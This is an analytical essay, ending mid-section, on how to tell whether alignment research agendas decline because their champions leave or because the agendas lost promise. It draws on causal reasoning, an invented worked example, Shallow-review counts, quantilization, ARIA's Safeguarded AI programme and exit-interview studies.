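# Do alignment research agendas decline because their champions leave? How to tell departure from loss of promise

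## Why a departure followed by a decline proves little

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend, or, as Fortune (2025) put it, to keep AI "working toward human goals and values, not against them". Researchers disagree about what kind of work would achieve this for systems far more capable than people, so the field has developed as a collection of agendas. Each agenda is a connected set of research problems, with a view of why solving them would help align AI systems. For example, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) groups eight research areas around the question of which design principles would best keep learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as those systems become more intelligent and autonomous. Researchers write agendas partly to recruit others. According to *Research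 Agendas*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts a lot of alignment writing, an agenda can cover both work its writers are doing and work they would like others to do.

Many agendas have a champion, the person who does most to develop, explain and find support for them. Research on innovation in companies also uses the term, and *Promotors and Champions of Innovation* describes a champion as someone who takes up a new idea with enthusiasm and self-motivation, whether or not anyone has assigned them to it. In alignment, an agenda can be so closely tied to its champion that people describe an organisation's work by that person's name. For example, *PSA*, a 2026 forum post about who works on aligning superintelligent systems, describes the staff of the Alignment Research Center as working on "a research bet by Paul Christiano".

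Some agendas fade after their champions leave. The agenda of Taylor and colleagues is a disputed example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute planned to put half its team on it for at least a year (MIRI, 2016), but progress was slow, and people have since blamed both the loss of key researchers and the difficulty of the problems. If a promising agenda faded because its champion left, a funder could do a lot of good by paying someone to resume it. But the same grant would waste money and years of a researcher's time if the agenda had stopped being promising and the champion was just the first to notice.

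An agenda's promise is the expected value of further work on it, which may differ from anyone's opinion of that value. A champion departs when they stop working on the agenda, which may happen before or after they change employers. An agenda declines when there is a lasting fall in work on its problems, including work done under other names.

### Why one exit could matter

Work that several people are pushing forward can survive the loss of one of them. Nate Soares, a long-time leader of MIRI, has observed that leading alignment researchers mostly do not "stack", meaning that a team of four times as many would not finish in roughly a quarter of the time. Instead, he saw each new person with enough vision to lead start in a new direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky's programme and Christiano's did not help each other, John Wentworth's arrival sped up neither of them, and Vanessa Kosoy's work overlapped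 with nobody's. Soares thinks fields are often built this way, with later generations following whichever pioneers found something good. A leader might find one or two people who saw things the same way and, with them and some operational support, go perhaps twice as fast. Soares had tried several ways of getting people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction, and had failed.

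Soares thinks capable newcomers stay out of each other's programmes because each follows a different intuition. If he is right, many agendas have no potential successor, and losing the one person who could lead them might well end them. But this is one insider's impression of a handful of people with strong visions of their own. Capable newcomers may also pass over an agenda because they judge it unpromising, in which case the lack of a successor is itself weak evidence that the agenda lacks promise.

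A departure can do harm in four ways. The most obvious is lost labour, which matters more in a small agenda. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that three people worked full-time on the learning-theoretic agenda, Kosoy's attempt at a mathematical theory of agents. Its estimate was one to five for brain-like AGI safety, which looks for the circuitry behind human social instincts, and more than 500 for iterative alignment, the routine tuning of models' outputs by company teams. These numbers are rough, because Arb's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, but the gap is too large for any plausible error to explain. Losing one person removes a third of the labour from an agenda of three, but less than 0.2% from an agenda of more than 500. When an agenda has only one worker, that person's departure is itself the start of the decline, and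 the remaining questions are why they left and why nobody replaced them.

When a champion leaves, an agenda can also lose knowledge that nobody wrote down. Soares explains the lack of stacking by arguing that most people cannot make progress in this area without an intuition to guide them, and that such intuitions are rare and differ from person to person. Papers preserve results and problem statements, but they are much worse at preserving a sense of which problem was close to being solved, or a record of approaches that failed too early to be worth writing up. This loss is hard to observe from outside, because a successor who is stuck without the champion's intuitions looks just like one who is stuck because the problem is hopeless.

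A departure can also take away an agenda's advocacy and funding. *Raising Radicals*, a study of innovative ventures inside Fortune 1000 firms, describes a "dual-role" champion who both promotes the product and sponsors it within the organisation. Its preliminary results also suggest that champions from top management tend to appear when a venture is expensive and visible. An alignment researcher who leads the work, writes the grant applications and runs the institute is in a similar position, and if they leave, the agenda loses all three contributions at once. The parallel is loose because the study covers how firms get ventures going, not what happens when a champion quits.

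The last kind of harm comes from what other people read into the exit. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, and it counted his exit among several "reassuring moves". Funders and junior researchers notice such exits, and they may react in much the same way when a champion leaves for family reasons, particularly if nobody explains the exit in public. This can harm even large agendas that hardly depend on the champion's own work.

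### Other routes to the same sequence

So departures could plausibly cause declines. The trouble is that several other causal stories produce exactly the same sequence of events. Here they are as small causal graphs, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

```
1.  departure ---> decline

2.  departure <--- falling promise ---> decline

3.  decline ---> departure

4.  departure <--- outside change ---> decline
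```

In the second story the agenda's promise falls, perhaps because its main problems turn out to be intractable. The champion sees this and leaves. Everyone else sees it too, sooner or later, and the work dries up. Falling promise is then a confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the effect, so that the two occur together even if neither causes the other. (*Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs*, a guide to such diagrams, uses the term "common cause" for a variable that lies upstream of two others.)

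Early retirement is a good everyday analogy. People who retire early tend to die sooner. *Mortality and life expectancy of professional fire fighters in Hamburg, Germany* found raised mortality among firefighters who retired early, and reports that Shell Oil employees in the United States who retired at 55 had 1.89 times the mortality, over the next ten years, of those who carried on working. Retirement need not be the cause, because poor health raises mortality and also strongly predicts early exit from work. *The differentiated roles of health in the transition from work to retirement* cites a systematic review in which nine of ten studies found that poor health predicts early exit. But illness may not explain the whole difference. In a British study that the Hamburg paper cites, men who had retired early for reasons other than illness still had 1.87 times the mortality of employed men.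 Either retirement does some harm or some of those men had unrecorded health problems, and we can't tell which from the figure alone. Similarly, if agendas still decline after we exclude every champion known to have lost faith, either the departures did some harm or some of the remaining champions had unrecorded doubts.

In the third explanation, the decline causes the departure. Collaborators leave, a grant lapses, people stop coming to the seminar, and the champion, who has stayed longer than anyone, finally leaves too. Outsiders who were watching only the champion date the decline from that departure.

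In the fourth story, something outside the agenda affects both the person and the work, such as a new AI paradigm, a funding collapse or the closure of an institution. One commenter on *PSA* blamed a change of paradigm for a slump across theoretical alignment. Five years earlier, the commenter argued, people assumed that human-level AI would need deep insights into intelligence, and hoped that the same insights would help to steer it. Large language models then came from computing power, data and trial and error, and it became hard to see where abstract theory fitted in. Another commenter disagreed, saying that the Alignment Research Center's theoretical methods are meant for language models. The outside change can also happen at an employer. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the OpenAI staff once focused on the long-term risks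 of very powerful AI had left within several months. Arb Research later found no named successor to Superalignment, OpenAI's former programme for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. When that many people leave one company at about the same time, a cause inside the company seems more likely than all their work losing promise at once.

An outside change may not affect an agenda's promise. If a funder goes bankrupt, the problems are as worthwhile as they were before. But a new paradigm may make the problems irrelevant, and then the fourth story is a version of the second in which the outside change causes the loss of promise.

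More than one of the four stories can be true at once. A champion may leave because promise is falling and do further damage by leaving. The first and third stories can also both hold, if early decline pushes the champion out and the exit deepens the later decline. Showing this in the usual kind of causal graph requires splitting "decline" into an early and a late part, because, as *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* explains, these graphs allow no cycles.

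### Promise, the champion's opinion of it, and better offers

Falling promise affects a champion's decision to leave through the champion's estimate of it, because nobody can see promise directly. That estimate can be too high or too low. Champions may give up on a good agenda after a bad year, or hold on to a poor one because their reputation rests on it. They may also leave because they expect the agenda to become less promising, just as some people who can still work retire early because they expect their health to get worse.

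Estimates of an agenda's promise can fall for reasons that have little to do with whether its problems are solvable. According to Transformer, Garriga-Alonso had come to think that current strategies would be enough, so more speculative alignment work would add little. He did not complain that such work was intractable. If he is right, many agendas have become less promising, because promise depends on need as well as tractability. Otherwise, only his estimate has fallen. Judging by its title, the article that reported his exit took the view that alignment is far from solved.

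A third factor is the appeal of alternatives. A champion can think as well of an agenda as ever and still leave because something else looks better. Jessica Taylor left partly for this reason, writing in *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* that she found "other things to feel better to think about and work on". A commenter on *PSA* pointed out that incremental work on existing models looks more exciting as AI improves, because the practical problems move closer to the long-run ones. A theoretical agenda could lose its champion to that pull without becoming less valuable. But a pull strong enough to move the champion will probably move some of the collaborators too, which makes it a confounder.

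### Two counterfactual questions

A counterfactual is what would have happened had one thing been different. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, an overview written for epidemiologists, defines a causal effect in a single case as a difference between the outcome under one condition and the outcome under a stated alternative. For an agenda that faded after its champion left, two counterfactual questions matter:

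- Would the agenda have declined had the champion stayed?
- Would the champion have stayed had the agenda's prospects held?

Whether the agenda would have declined if its champion had stayed is a separate question from whether the champion would have left if the agenda's prospects had held up. If the agenda would have declined anyway, and the champion left only because its prospects weakened, then loss of promise explains both events. If the agenda would have survived had the champion stayed, but the champion was leaving regardless, then the departure caused a viable agenda to decline. Weakening prospects might also drive out a champion who could have kept the agenda alive by staying, since a determined person can keep a middling programme going for years. Both explanations are then true, so people arguing for one against the other will never settle it. If the agenda would have declined anyway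 and the champion left for unrelated reasons, the timing is a coincidence or the result of some outside change.

Causes are harder to separate when others read a departure as a signal. Suppose an agenda loses promise, only its champion notices, and everyone else leaves because the champion did. Loss of promise started the process, but the work would have continued if the champion had kept quiet and stayed, so by the counterfactual definition the departure is a cause of the decline. The departure may even have been useful, if it spared people years of work on a hopeless problem.

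"Had the champion stayed" is also ambiguous, because the champion could have stayed fully committed or stayed after losing faith in the agenda. Höfler treats choosing the comparison condition as the first difficulty in assessing any causal effect. Comparing a departure with the case where the champion stays but has lost faith is often more realistic. It also makes the departure look less harmful, because a half-hearted leader might not have prevented much of the decline.

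Nobody can observe both what happened to an agenda after its champion left and what would have happened had the champion stayed. Höfler's general rule is that a single case seldom reveals what caused its outcome, so researchers have to settle for averages over many cases. His exception is ballistic evidence that matches a bullet found in a body to a particular gun. A declining agenda only occasionally leaves comparable evidence, such as a grant that lapsed because its terms named the champion.

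### One hundred invented agendas

An example with invented numbers shows how far the raw record can mislead. Fifty agendas have good prospects and 50 have poor ones. Champions leave 10 of the good agendas and 40 of the poor ones. A good agenda declines 20% of the time if its champion stays and 40% of the time if the champion leaves. For a poor agenda, the figures are 80% and 90%.

| Prospects | Champion | Agendas | Chance of decline | Declines |
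|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | stays | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| Good | leaves | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Poor | stays | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Poor | leaves | 40 | 90% | 36 |

An outsider can see departures and declines but not an agenda's prospects. Of the 50 agendas that lost their champion, 40 (80%) declined, compared with 16 (32%) of the 50 that kept theirs. That gap of 48 percentage points looks like strong evidence that departures cause decline.

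If the champions of these same 50 agendas had stayed, 2 of the 10 good agendas would have declined instead of 4, and 32 of the 40 poor ones instead of 36. So 34 of the 50 would have declined anyway, and the departures caused only 6 of the 40 declines that followed them, or 15%. Those 6 declines raised the decline rate by 12 percentage points, a quarter of the raw gap. The other 36 points arose because champions mostly left agendas that were already in trouble.

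We can also use the example to answer the second counterfactual question. Champions left 40 of the 50 poor agendas. If they had left at the same rate as champions of good agendas, they would have left only 10. So poor prospects caused 30 of the 50 total departures, assuming that the two groups of champions were otherwise alike and that nobody stayed because an agenda's prospects were poor.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, supply the general formula behind the 15%. They call the quantity the probability of necessity: the probability that an effect would not have happened without the cause, given that both did happen. If a departure can never save an agenda, it equals the overall share of declines, minus the share there would have been had every champion stayed, divided by the share of cases with both a departure and a decline. Overall, 56 of the 100 agendas declined.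 Had all 100 champions stayed, 50 would have (10 good and 40 poor). Departure and decline occurred together in 40. That gives:

(0.56 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 0.15

The usual estimate, without the correction for confounding, is one minus the ratio of the two raw rates, 1 − 32/80, or 60%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often assigned legal responsibility when a harm is more than twice as common among people exposed to a risk as among the unexposed. That threshold corresponds to "more probable than not" as long as nothing confounds the comparison. Here declines are two and a half times as common after departures, so a court that applied the rule would hold the departing champion responsible in all 40 cases and would be wrong in 34.

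Collecting more cases of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose instead that departures have no effect, and that good agendas decline 16% of the time and poor ones 96%. The outsider still sees the same 80% and 32%. Or suppose that prospects make no difference, and that agendas decline 80% of the time without a champion and 32% of the time with one. The outsider sees the same figures, but now 24 of the 40 declines are due to departure. The same record is therefore consistent with departure causing 0, 6 or 24 of the declines. Tian and Pearl prove more generally that, without further assumptions, observed frequencies leave the probability of necessity anywhere between zero and one.

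Knowing how promising an agenda was gives a better estimate of whether the departure caused its decline. Among the good agendas in the original example, 4 declined after a departure, and 2 of those would not have declined otherwise, so the chance that the departure was to blame is 50%. Among the poor ones, 36 declined after a departure, and the departure was to blame for 4 of those declines, or 11%. Anyone who could establish what state an agenda was in before its champion left, without relying on the champion's word, would learn more from that than from the order of events.

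The 15% figure assumes that departures never save an agenda that would otherwise have declined. They might, for instance by letting someone drop a framing that the founder would not give up. If departures do save some agendas, 6 is the number of declines they caused minus the number they prevented, so they caused more than 6. The formulas in *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025), which use a background variable such as prospects, then give a range of 15% to 30%, or 6 to 12 of the 40 declines. The example also treats agendas as independent of one another, but a champion who leaves one agenda often joins another, so the same move that weakens the first may strengthen the second.

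The result also depends on the period the outsider observes, because a decline counts as caused by the departure only if the agenda would otherwise have survived to the end of that period. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* explains that epidemiologists distinguish exposures necessary for a disease to occur at all from those necessary only for it to occur when it did. A departure is of the second kind if it ends an agenda in 2018 that would otherwise have lasted until 2021. An outsider would attribute that decline to the departure if they checked in 2019, but not if they checked in 2025.

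## Establishing what declined and in what order

People call an agenda dead when its name disappears, when researchers stop using its method, or when work stops on the problem its founders wanted to solve. Here, decline means only a lasting fall in work on that problem. People can easily mistake a lost name or a disbanded team for decline.

OpenAI's Superalignment team has a fairly clear end date, but the problem it worked on does not. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the second in a yearly series, catalogues alignment agendas and the people, papers and money behind them. Its "Graveyard" of inactive agendas includes an entry that reads only "OpenAI Superalignment Team". A reader asked whether the team had gone too, since press coverage had described it as dissolved and its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left. The reader had also seen no new OpenAI work towards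 the team's stated goal, a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. A reviewer replied that OpenAI's Alignment Science group was doing related work with some of the same people, and that the agenda was active elsewhere in the field. The reader accepted that the agenda was still active.

Other entries in the Graveyard are just as mixed. One is "Krueger Lab Cambridge", although the same review lists the Krueger Lab as active at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Another is MIRI's agent foundations team, with a note that some of its members still work on alignment elsewhere. A year later, Arb Research listed ten outputs under agent foundations.

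An agenda can also grow after its original name falls out of use. The 2024 review found no public output that year from Anthropic's "externalised reasoning oversight", the idea of making a language model think aloud and checking its reasoning for signs of danger. In the next edition, Arb Research listed 17 outputs under "chain of thought monitoring", which is largely the same idea, so anyone who searched only for the old name would have wrongly concluded that the agenda had ended.

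### What can be counted

The obvious things to count are papers, posts, full-time researchers and grants. The Shallow reviews cover all of these, though the 2025 edition dropped the funding figures. Here are some entries from the last two editions:

| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Links in the whole review | about 300 | about 800 |
| Outputs listed, mild optimisation | 3 | 4 |
| Outputs listed, guaranteed-safe AI | 3 | 5 |
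| Full-time researchers, guaranteed-safe AI | 10–50 | 10–100 |
| Full-time researchers, learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 3 |
| Full-time researchers, iterative alignment | over 1,000 | over 500 |

The total number of links rose by a factor of 2.7. Arb Research explains that the reviewers "looked harder and the field has grown", and puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. If output grew at the same rate, growth would explain a rise from 300 links to 360, and harder searching would explain the rest. An agenda with steady output should then seem to have more than doubled. Mild optimisation, which tries to build AI that settles for good enough instead of maximising, went from three outputs to four, so its share of all links halved from 1% to 0.5%.

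That might be a real decline, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. The reviewers list only "some outputs" for each agenda. The 2025 edition also puts a paper on "soft maximization" by Jobst Heitzig under another heading, although the previous year's edition named him under mild optimisation. Moving it to mild optimisation would raise that agenda's 2025 count by a quarter.

The headcounts are no more reliable as evidence of decline. The reported headcount for iterative alignment halved in a year when the field grew, but both figures are rough lower bounds, so the true number may well have risen.

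Changes in the categories matter more for this question. Arb's reviewers describe their 2025 categories as "less charisma-based and more about solution type". The 2024 edition had a heading called "Anthropic: Bowman/Perez", for work on getting truthful answers from models whose output people can't check, but the 2025 edition does not. A category named after its champions may disappear because they leave or because the reviewers reorganise the list. In either case, we can't tell from the missing heading whether anyone stopped working on the problem.

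The measures also respond at different speeds. A grant reflects what a funder believed when awarding it, which may be years before the money runs out. Papers on an agenda can keep appearing for a year or more after people have stopped working on it. Hiring usually changes sooner. An investigator who dates the decline by papers and the departure by a resignation letter will therefore tend to date the decline too late relative to the departure.

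### What the counts miss

All of these counts rely on public information. Arb Research warns that its figures are therefore off by an unknown factor, and that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that could already be written up as a paper. Its count leaves out private documents and chat servers, where a lot of early theoretical work happens. An organisation may also choose to keep its results private, as MIRI later did. The 2025 review has a separate list for groups that are active but have published no technical safety work that year, such as the company Conjecture with its "cognitive software" agenda. This is a sensible precaution, because a publication count can't distinguish these groups from inactive ones.

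The search method can make an agenda appear to decline after its champion leaves. Arb Research collected papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, plus every paper by about 120 safety researchers. If the champion is one of the 120, the search finds all their papers, whatever words they use. But it may miss papers by a little-known successor who continues the same work in the vocabulary of control theory or statistics. The count would then fall when the champion left, even if the amount of work stayed the same. The reviewers also read forum posts and curated lists, which reduces this bias but probably doesn't remove it.

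A narrower search can similarly miscount people who change jobs. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers research on safe AI development at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. That scope suits a study of companies, but using such a count to track an agenda would record a loss if a researcher left OpenAI for a charity and kept working on the same problem.

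The entries themselves are also sometimes wrong. A commenter whose group appears in the 2025 review reported that the three paper titles listed for it seemed to have been invented by a language model, although the links led to real work. The number of outputs was correct, but the titles would have misled anyone using them to judge what the group worked on.

For a single agenda, it is better to take the original list of problems, search for work on each one under whatever terms people now use, and then ask the people involved. Arb's reviewers asked them about most of the agendas they listed as inactive or without public output, which makes those entries more trustworthy than the raw counts.

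### Abandoned, and correctly abandoned

In one online discussion, someone asked which alignment ideas the field had "approximately" abandoned, and suggested six. These included quantilization, microscope AI (inspecting a trained model's internals to learn what it knows, instead of letting it act) and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI works out a person's goals by cooperating with them. An early commenter asked whether this meant "correctly abandoned" or only that people seemed to have stopped working on the ideas. The original poster meant the latter.

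Whether people stopped working on an agenda is a separate question from whether they were right to stop. One participant agreed that researchers had largely abandoned CIRL but called it basically the right idea, though hard to make robust when its assumptions are wrong.

Participants disagreed even about whether these agendas had been abandoned. One expected people to return to microscope AI once a training run looked dangerous and nobody knew how to control the result. Another doubted that anyone had abandoned it. A third argued that market making, a scheme for getting AI to help people judge answers, was no more abandoned than rival schemes such as debate, since it was hard to get any of them working. Arb Research listed five outputs in 2025 under assistance games, the broader framework that includes CIRL. The discussion consists of a handful of informal opinions, but it suggests that claims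 that everyone dropped an agenda need checking, even when insiders make them.

### Quantilization and the KL penalty

The most interesting claim in that discussion was that the field had stopped using the name "quantilization" but had adopted the method. Testing that claim requires a little mathematics.

Suppose an AI has a score for each possible action, and the score is an imperfect guide to what people want. An AI that always takes the top-scoring action will tend to find the actions whose scores are most badly inflated. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor developed at MIRI, starts instead from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the things a person might do in the same situation. The AI ranks these by score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks at random from what is left. If γ(a) is the trusted probability of action *a*, the new probability is:

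π(a) = γ(a) / q for actions in the best fraction, and 0 for all others

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. If the trusted distribution leads to disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 causes a disaster at most one time in 100,000, however wrong the scores are.

The supposed replacement comes from the training of language models. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust a model so that it produces outputs with higher scores. They often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

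KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) ln[π(a) / γ(a)]

The penalty is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become. Maximising the average score minus β times the penalty gives probabilities proportional to γ(a) × exp(score(a)/β). One participant called this basically a more elegant version of quantilization, and added that developers had adopted it by accident because outputs became garbled without it.

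Quantilization and the KL penalty both start from a trusted distribution and shift it towards high scores by a limited amount. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 has a KL divergence of ln 10, or about 2.3. But the KL penalty limits the average shift across actions, whereas quantilization limits the shift towards each action. A model with the same divergence can raise the chance of that one-in-a-million disaster to about 20% if it leaves the relative odds of everything else unchanged. Training with the penalty will produce this result if the disaster scores about 12.4β higher than everything else. So the two methods behave alike when the scores are roughly right, but very differently in the rare, badly scored cases that quantilization was supposed to guard against.

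The same participant also pointed out that developers can train in several stages and measure the penalty in each stage against the model from the previous one, so small permitted steps can add up to a large drift. Quantilization would have the same problem. After three rounds with *q* = 0.1, an action could be 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start. And since developers adopted the penalty for other reasons, they could drop it without anyone noticing a loss of safety.

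I would therefore be wrong to count every use of the penalty as work on Taylor's problem.

Engineers who add the penalty to keep text readable are using a weaker relative of the method without studying the underlying problem. Some researchers do study how far such a penalty can be trusted. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists at least two papers on that question, *Catastrophic Goodhart* and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, though neither appears under mild optimisation. Research on the problem therefore continues under other headings, although the name is less used and the guarantee has been lost.

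### Putting the events in order

Once it is clear what declined, the next step is to date the decline, because a departure cannot have caused a decline that had already begun. The timeline needs separate dates for when the champion decided to leave, when colleagues found out, when the public found out and when the champion stopped working on the agenda. It also needs dates for the last new hires, the first cancelled plans and the drop in output. Announcements usually come after decisions, so a press release gives only the latest date the decision could have been made.

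If work on an agenda declined before its champion left, the departure did not start the decline, though it may have made it worse. We learn much less if the champion left first, because they may just have been the first to notice that the agenda was becoming less promising.

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has a better-documented timeline than most alignment agendas. It aimed to put mathematical guarantees on what AI systems do. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, spent five years developing the vision behind it and was its first director.

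| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | ARIA publishes the original thesis |
| Mid-2024 | The programme gets under way |
| By 28 November 2025 | Dalrymple cancels the second phase of machine learning research |
| By 30 April 2026 | Nora Ammann succeeds Dalrymple as director |
| May 2026 | Ammann publishes a revised thesis |
| End of 2027 | The programme is due to finish |

The original plan included mathematical tools, machine learning research to produce AI systems that could use them, and applications. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped choosing teams for the second phase of the machine learning work shortly before applications closed. The last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary capabilities, so a dedicated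 team would add much less. When he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody, the chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved.

In May 2026 Ammann reported in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million meant for machine learning, about 30% of the total budget, would stay in the programme and fund a broader and faster effort on the tools. In the original thesis, the programme had hoped to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", systems that check its output against a mathematical safety specification. Ammann's second reason for changing course was that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

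According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems such as energy grids, but let the first-round projects run to their scheduled end. The existing contracts for the tools continued unchanged through the handover, and ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. The notices about the dropped round and the handover are undated, so we can't learn much about that cut from the order test.

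Here the name survived while part of the agenda ended, the reverse of what happened to quantilization. "Technical Area 2" used to mean the machine learning research, but after cancelling that work, ARIA gave the number to applications. Someone tracking the programme by label would mistakenly conclude that the original Technical Area 2 was flourishing. Work on the cancelled problem may not have declined at all. If Dalrymple was right, AI companies were already doing it on a far larger scale than ARIA could afford.

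### When people can see the exit coming

Dalrymple cancelled the machine learning phase while he was still director, so his later handover cannot simply explain the cancellation. But an agenda can decline before its champion leaves because people expect the departure. The champion may avoid starting projects that someone else would have to finish, and collaborators may start looking for other work.

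ARIA's directors have good reason to think ahead like this, because they typically serve three years, with a possible extension of two (*Term-limited by design*, 2026). Dalrymple handed over after almost three years, so he was well into his term when he cancelled the phase and might have expected a successor to supervise much of the research. Fixed terms can be useful natural experiments because they remove champions on a schedule, but everyone can prepare for a scheduled departure.

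A likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another, shows how much this weakens the test. Suppose a cut unrelated to an exit has a 60% chance of coming first. If the exit was a complete surprise, seeing the cut first rules out the exit as its cause. If people expected the exit, a cut caused by it might come first 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then only 60/30, or 2, which is weak evidence that the exit didn't cause the cut. These numbers are invented, but any realistic chance of anticipation has the same effect.

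Other details make anticipation look unlikely in this case. The chief technology officer suggested abandoning the selection, and Dalrymple recalled that it hadn't occurred to him that he could do so that late, which is hard to reconcile with a planned wind-down. Dalrymple also expanded the work on tools at the same time, which a director avoiding new commitments would have had little reason to do. Ammann, who had a new term ahead of her, did not restore the cancelled phase, but she had been part of the original conversation and so was not an independent judge.

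ARIA reports that Dalrymple "decided to transition" to the role of technical advisor, so the handover was not a complete departure either. The order of events also does not rule out that faster AI progress led to both the cut and his change of role. To rule out that the cut was made in anticipation of his stepping down, we would need to know when he and his colleagues first expected it, and ARIA has not published that date. For a director on a fixed term, it could be as early as the day of the appointment.

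## Reading the reasons people give for leaving

When a champion leaves before the work declines, we can't tell from the order of events whether they had lost faith in the agenda. We can ask them, or read what they said at the time, since few people know an agenda's weak points as well as its champion does. But many true reasons for leaving have nothing to do with the agenda's promise, and people often leave out or misremember the ones that do.

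### What each reason implies

| Stated reason | What it implies about promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The approach failed | Further work will probably yield less | Whether the whole approach is at fault, or one version of it |
| It was too hard, or a poor fit for me | This person made slow progress | Whether someone with other skills would do better |
| Something else looked better | The agenda ranked below an alternative | Whether the agenda got worse or the alternative got better |
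| The problem no longer seems to need solving | Success is worth less, if the forecast is right | Whether the forecast is right |
| Family or health | Nothing | Whether doubts made it easier to go |
| Conflict with an employer | Nothing about the problems themselves | Whether the conflict was about the agenda |

Only a claim that the approach failed bears directly on whether an agenda is promising, because it describes what happened when someone tried the work. Other people can repeat the attempt.

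A researcher who leaves because a problem is "too hard" may only be showing that they couldn't solve it themselves. If Soares is right that alignment researchers each rely on their own intuitions, one person may get stuck where another would not. The same complaint from several capable people with different backgrounds would be much better evidence that the problem is intractable.

Part of Jessica Taylor's explanation for leaving was that she had found something better to do. That judgment depends on the champion's other options as well as on the agenda, so someone with an outstanding alternative may be right to leave an agenda that is still the best use of a successor's time.

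A champion who leaves because they think the problem no longer needs solving is making an indirect claim about the agenda's promise. That claim depends on a forecast about AI in general, and years of work on one agenda don't make anyone especially good at such forecasts.

Conflict with an employer can also be about the agenda. A company's managers may refuse a team computing power because they think the work is unlikely to succeed. In that case, the managers' reasons are the ones to examine.

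People usually have more than one reason for leaving. Campion (1991), in *Meaning and Measurement of Turnover*, found that former employees of a university gave an average of 1.67 reasons each. Classifying reasons therefore makes more sense than classifying people.

### What leavers say at the time, and later

Campion's study also shows how much an official record can miss. It covered people who left the university's regular staff in 1987. For each of them, a supervisor had chosen a single reason on the form that released the final pay cheque. Between 3 and 15 months after the departures, Campion asked the leavers and their supervisors to explain them in their own words. For 278 departures he had all three accounts:

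| Share of all reasons given | Personnel files | Supervisors, later | Leavers, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with supervision | 0.4% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| Dissatisfied with working conditions | 0.4% | 4.1% | 7.6% |
| Lack of promotion | 1.1% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Personal factors | 11.3% | 9.0% | 3.0% |

Complaints about supervision were more than 20 times as common among the leavers' reasons as in the files, and leavers cited "personal factors" far less often. Leavers' tact can't explain all of the difference, because supervisors filled in the forms and had to write an explanation if they chose a sensitive reason. But the supervisors also hardly mentioned supervision in their later answers, so either the leavers hadn't told them or the supervisors preferred not to repeat it.

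Research on exit interviews, in which employers ask departing staff why they are leaving, supports the same conclusion. *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees' complaints* (König, Richter and Isak) describes a 1969 study by Lefkowitz and Katz that compared people's answers in these interviews with their answers to a later questionnaire. The two matched only weakly, and people seemed to have held back opinions and given more socially acceptable reasons in the interview. *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews* (Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon, 1988) reports a similar result from research by Hinrichs on professional staff. In three successive years, the mix of reasons managers heard in exit interviews did not correlate significantly with the mix in questionnaires the company later posted to leavers.

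The later answers are not necessarily the true ones. Memories fade, and someone who is unhappy in a new job may think better of the old one. Campion points out that his data can't show whether people already had the extra reasons when they left. Still, faulty memory alone seems unlikely to have produced so many more complaints about the boss.

Listeners may not allow for any of this. Johns surveyed 57 Australian personnel staff for *Human Resource Practitioners' Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, and 90% thought leavers answered honestly. The respondents had recruited one another, so they may have been unusually like-minded, but funders and forum readers have no obvious reason to be more sceptical.

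The reasons people give for leaving can mislead, even when they are true, if nobody asks the people who stayed. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* compared exit interviews with a study that followed nurses over time, and found that the interviews were weaker in that they lacked a comparison group. If a champion says they left because progress was slow, but colleagues who stayed complain about it just as much, slow progress can't be the whole explanation.

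### Courtesy and silence

Giacalone and colleagues asked 99 employees how they felt about 12 aspects of their jobs and how fully they would express those feelings in an exit interview, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). On seven of the 12, people with negative feelings said they would disclose significantly less than people with positive feelings. The gap was widest when managers discussed their own supervisor. Those with positive feelings averaged 4.56, and those with negative feelings averaged 3.22. For other staff, the averages were 3.94 and 3.67. The exit interviews were hypothetical, so the figures measure intentions. But a champion is more like a manager than a junior employee, and has more professional relationships to protect.

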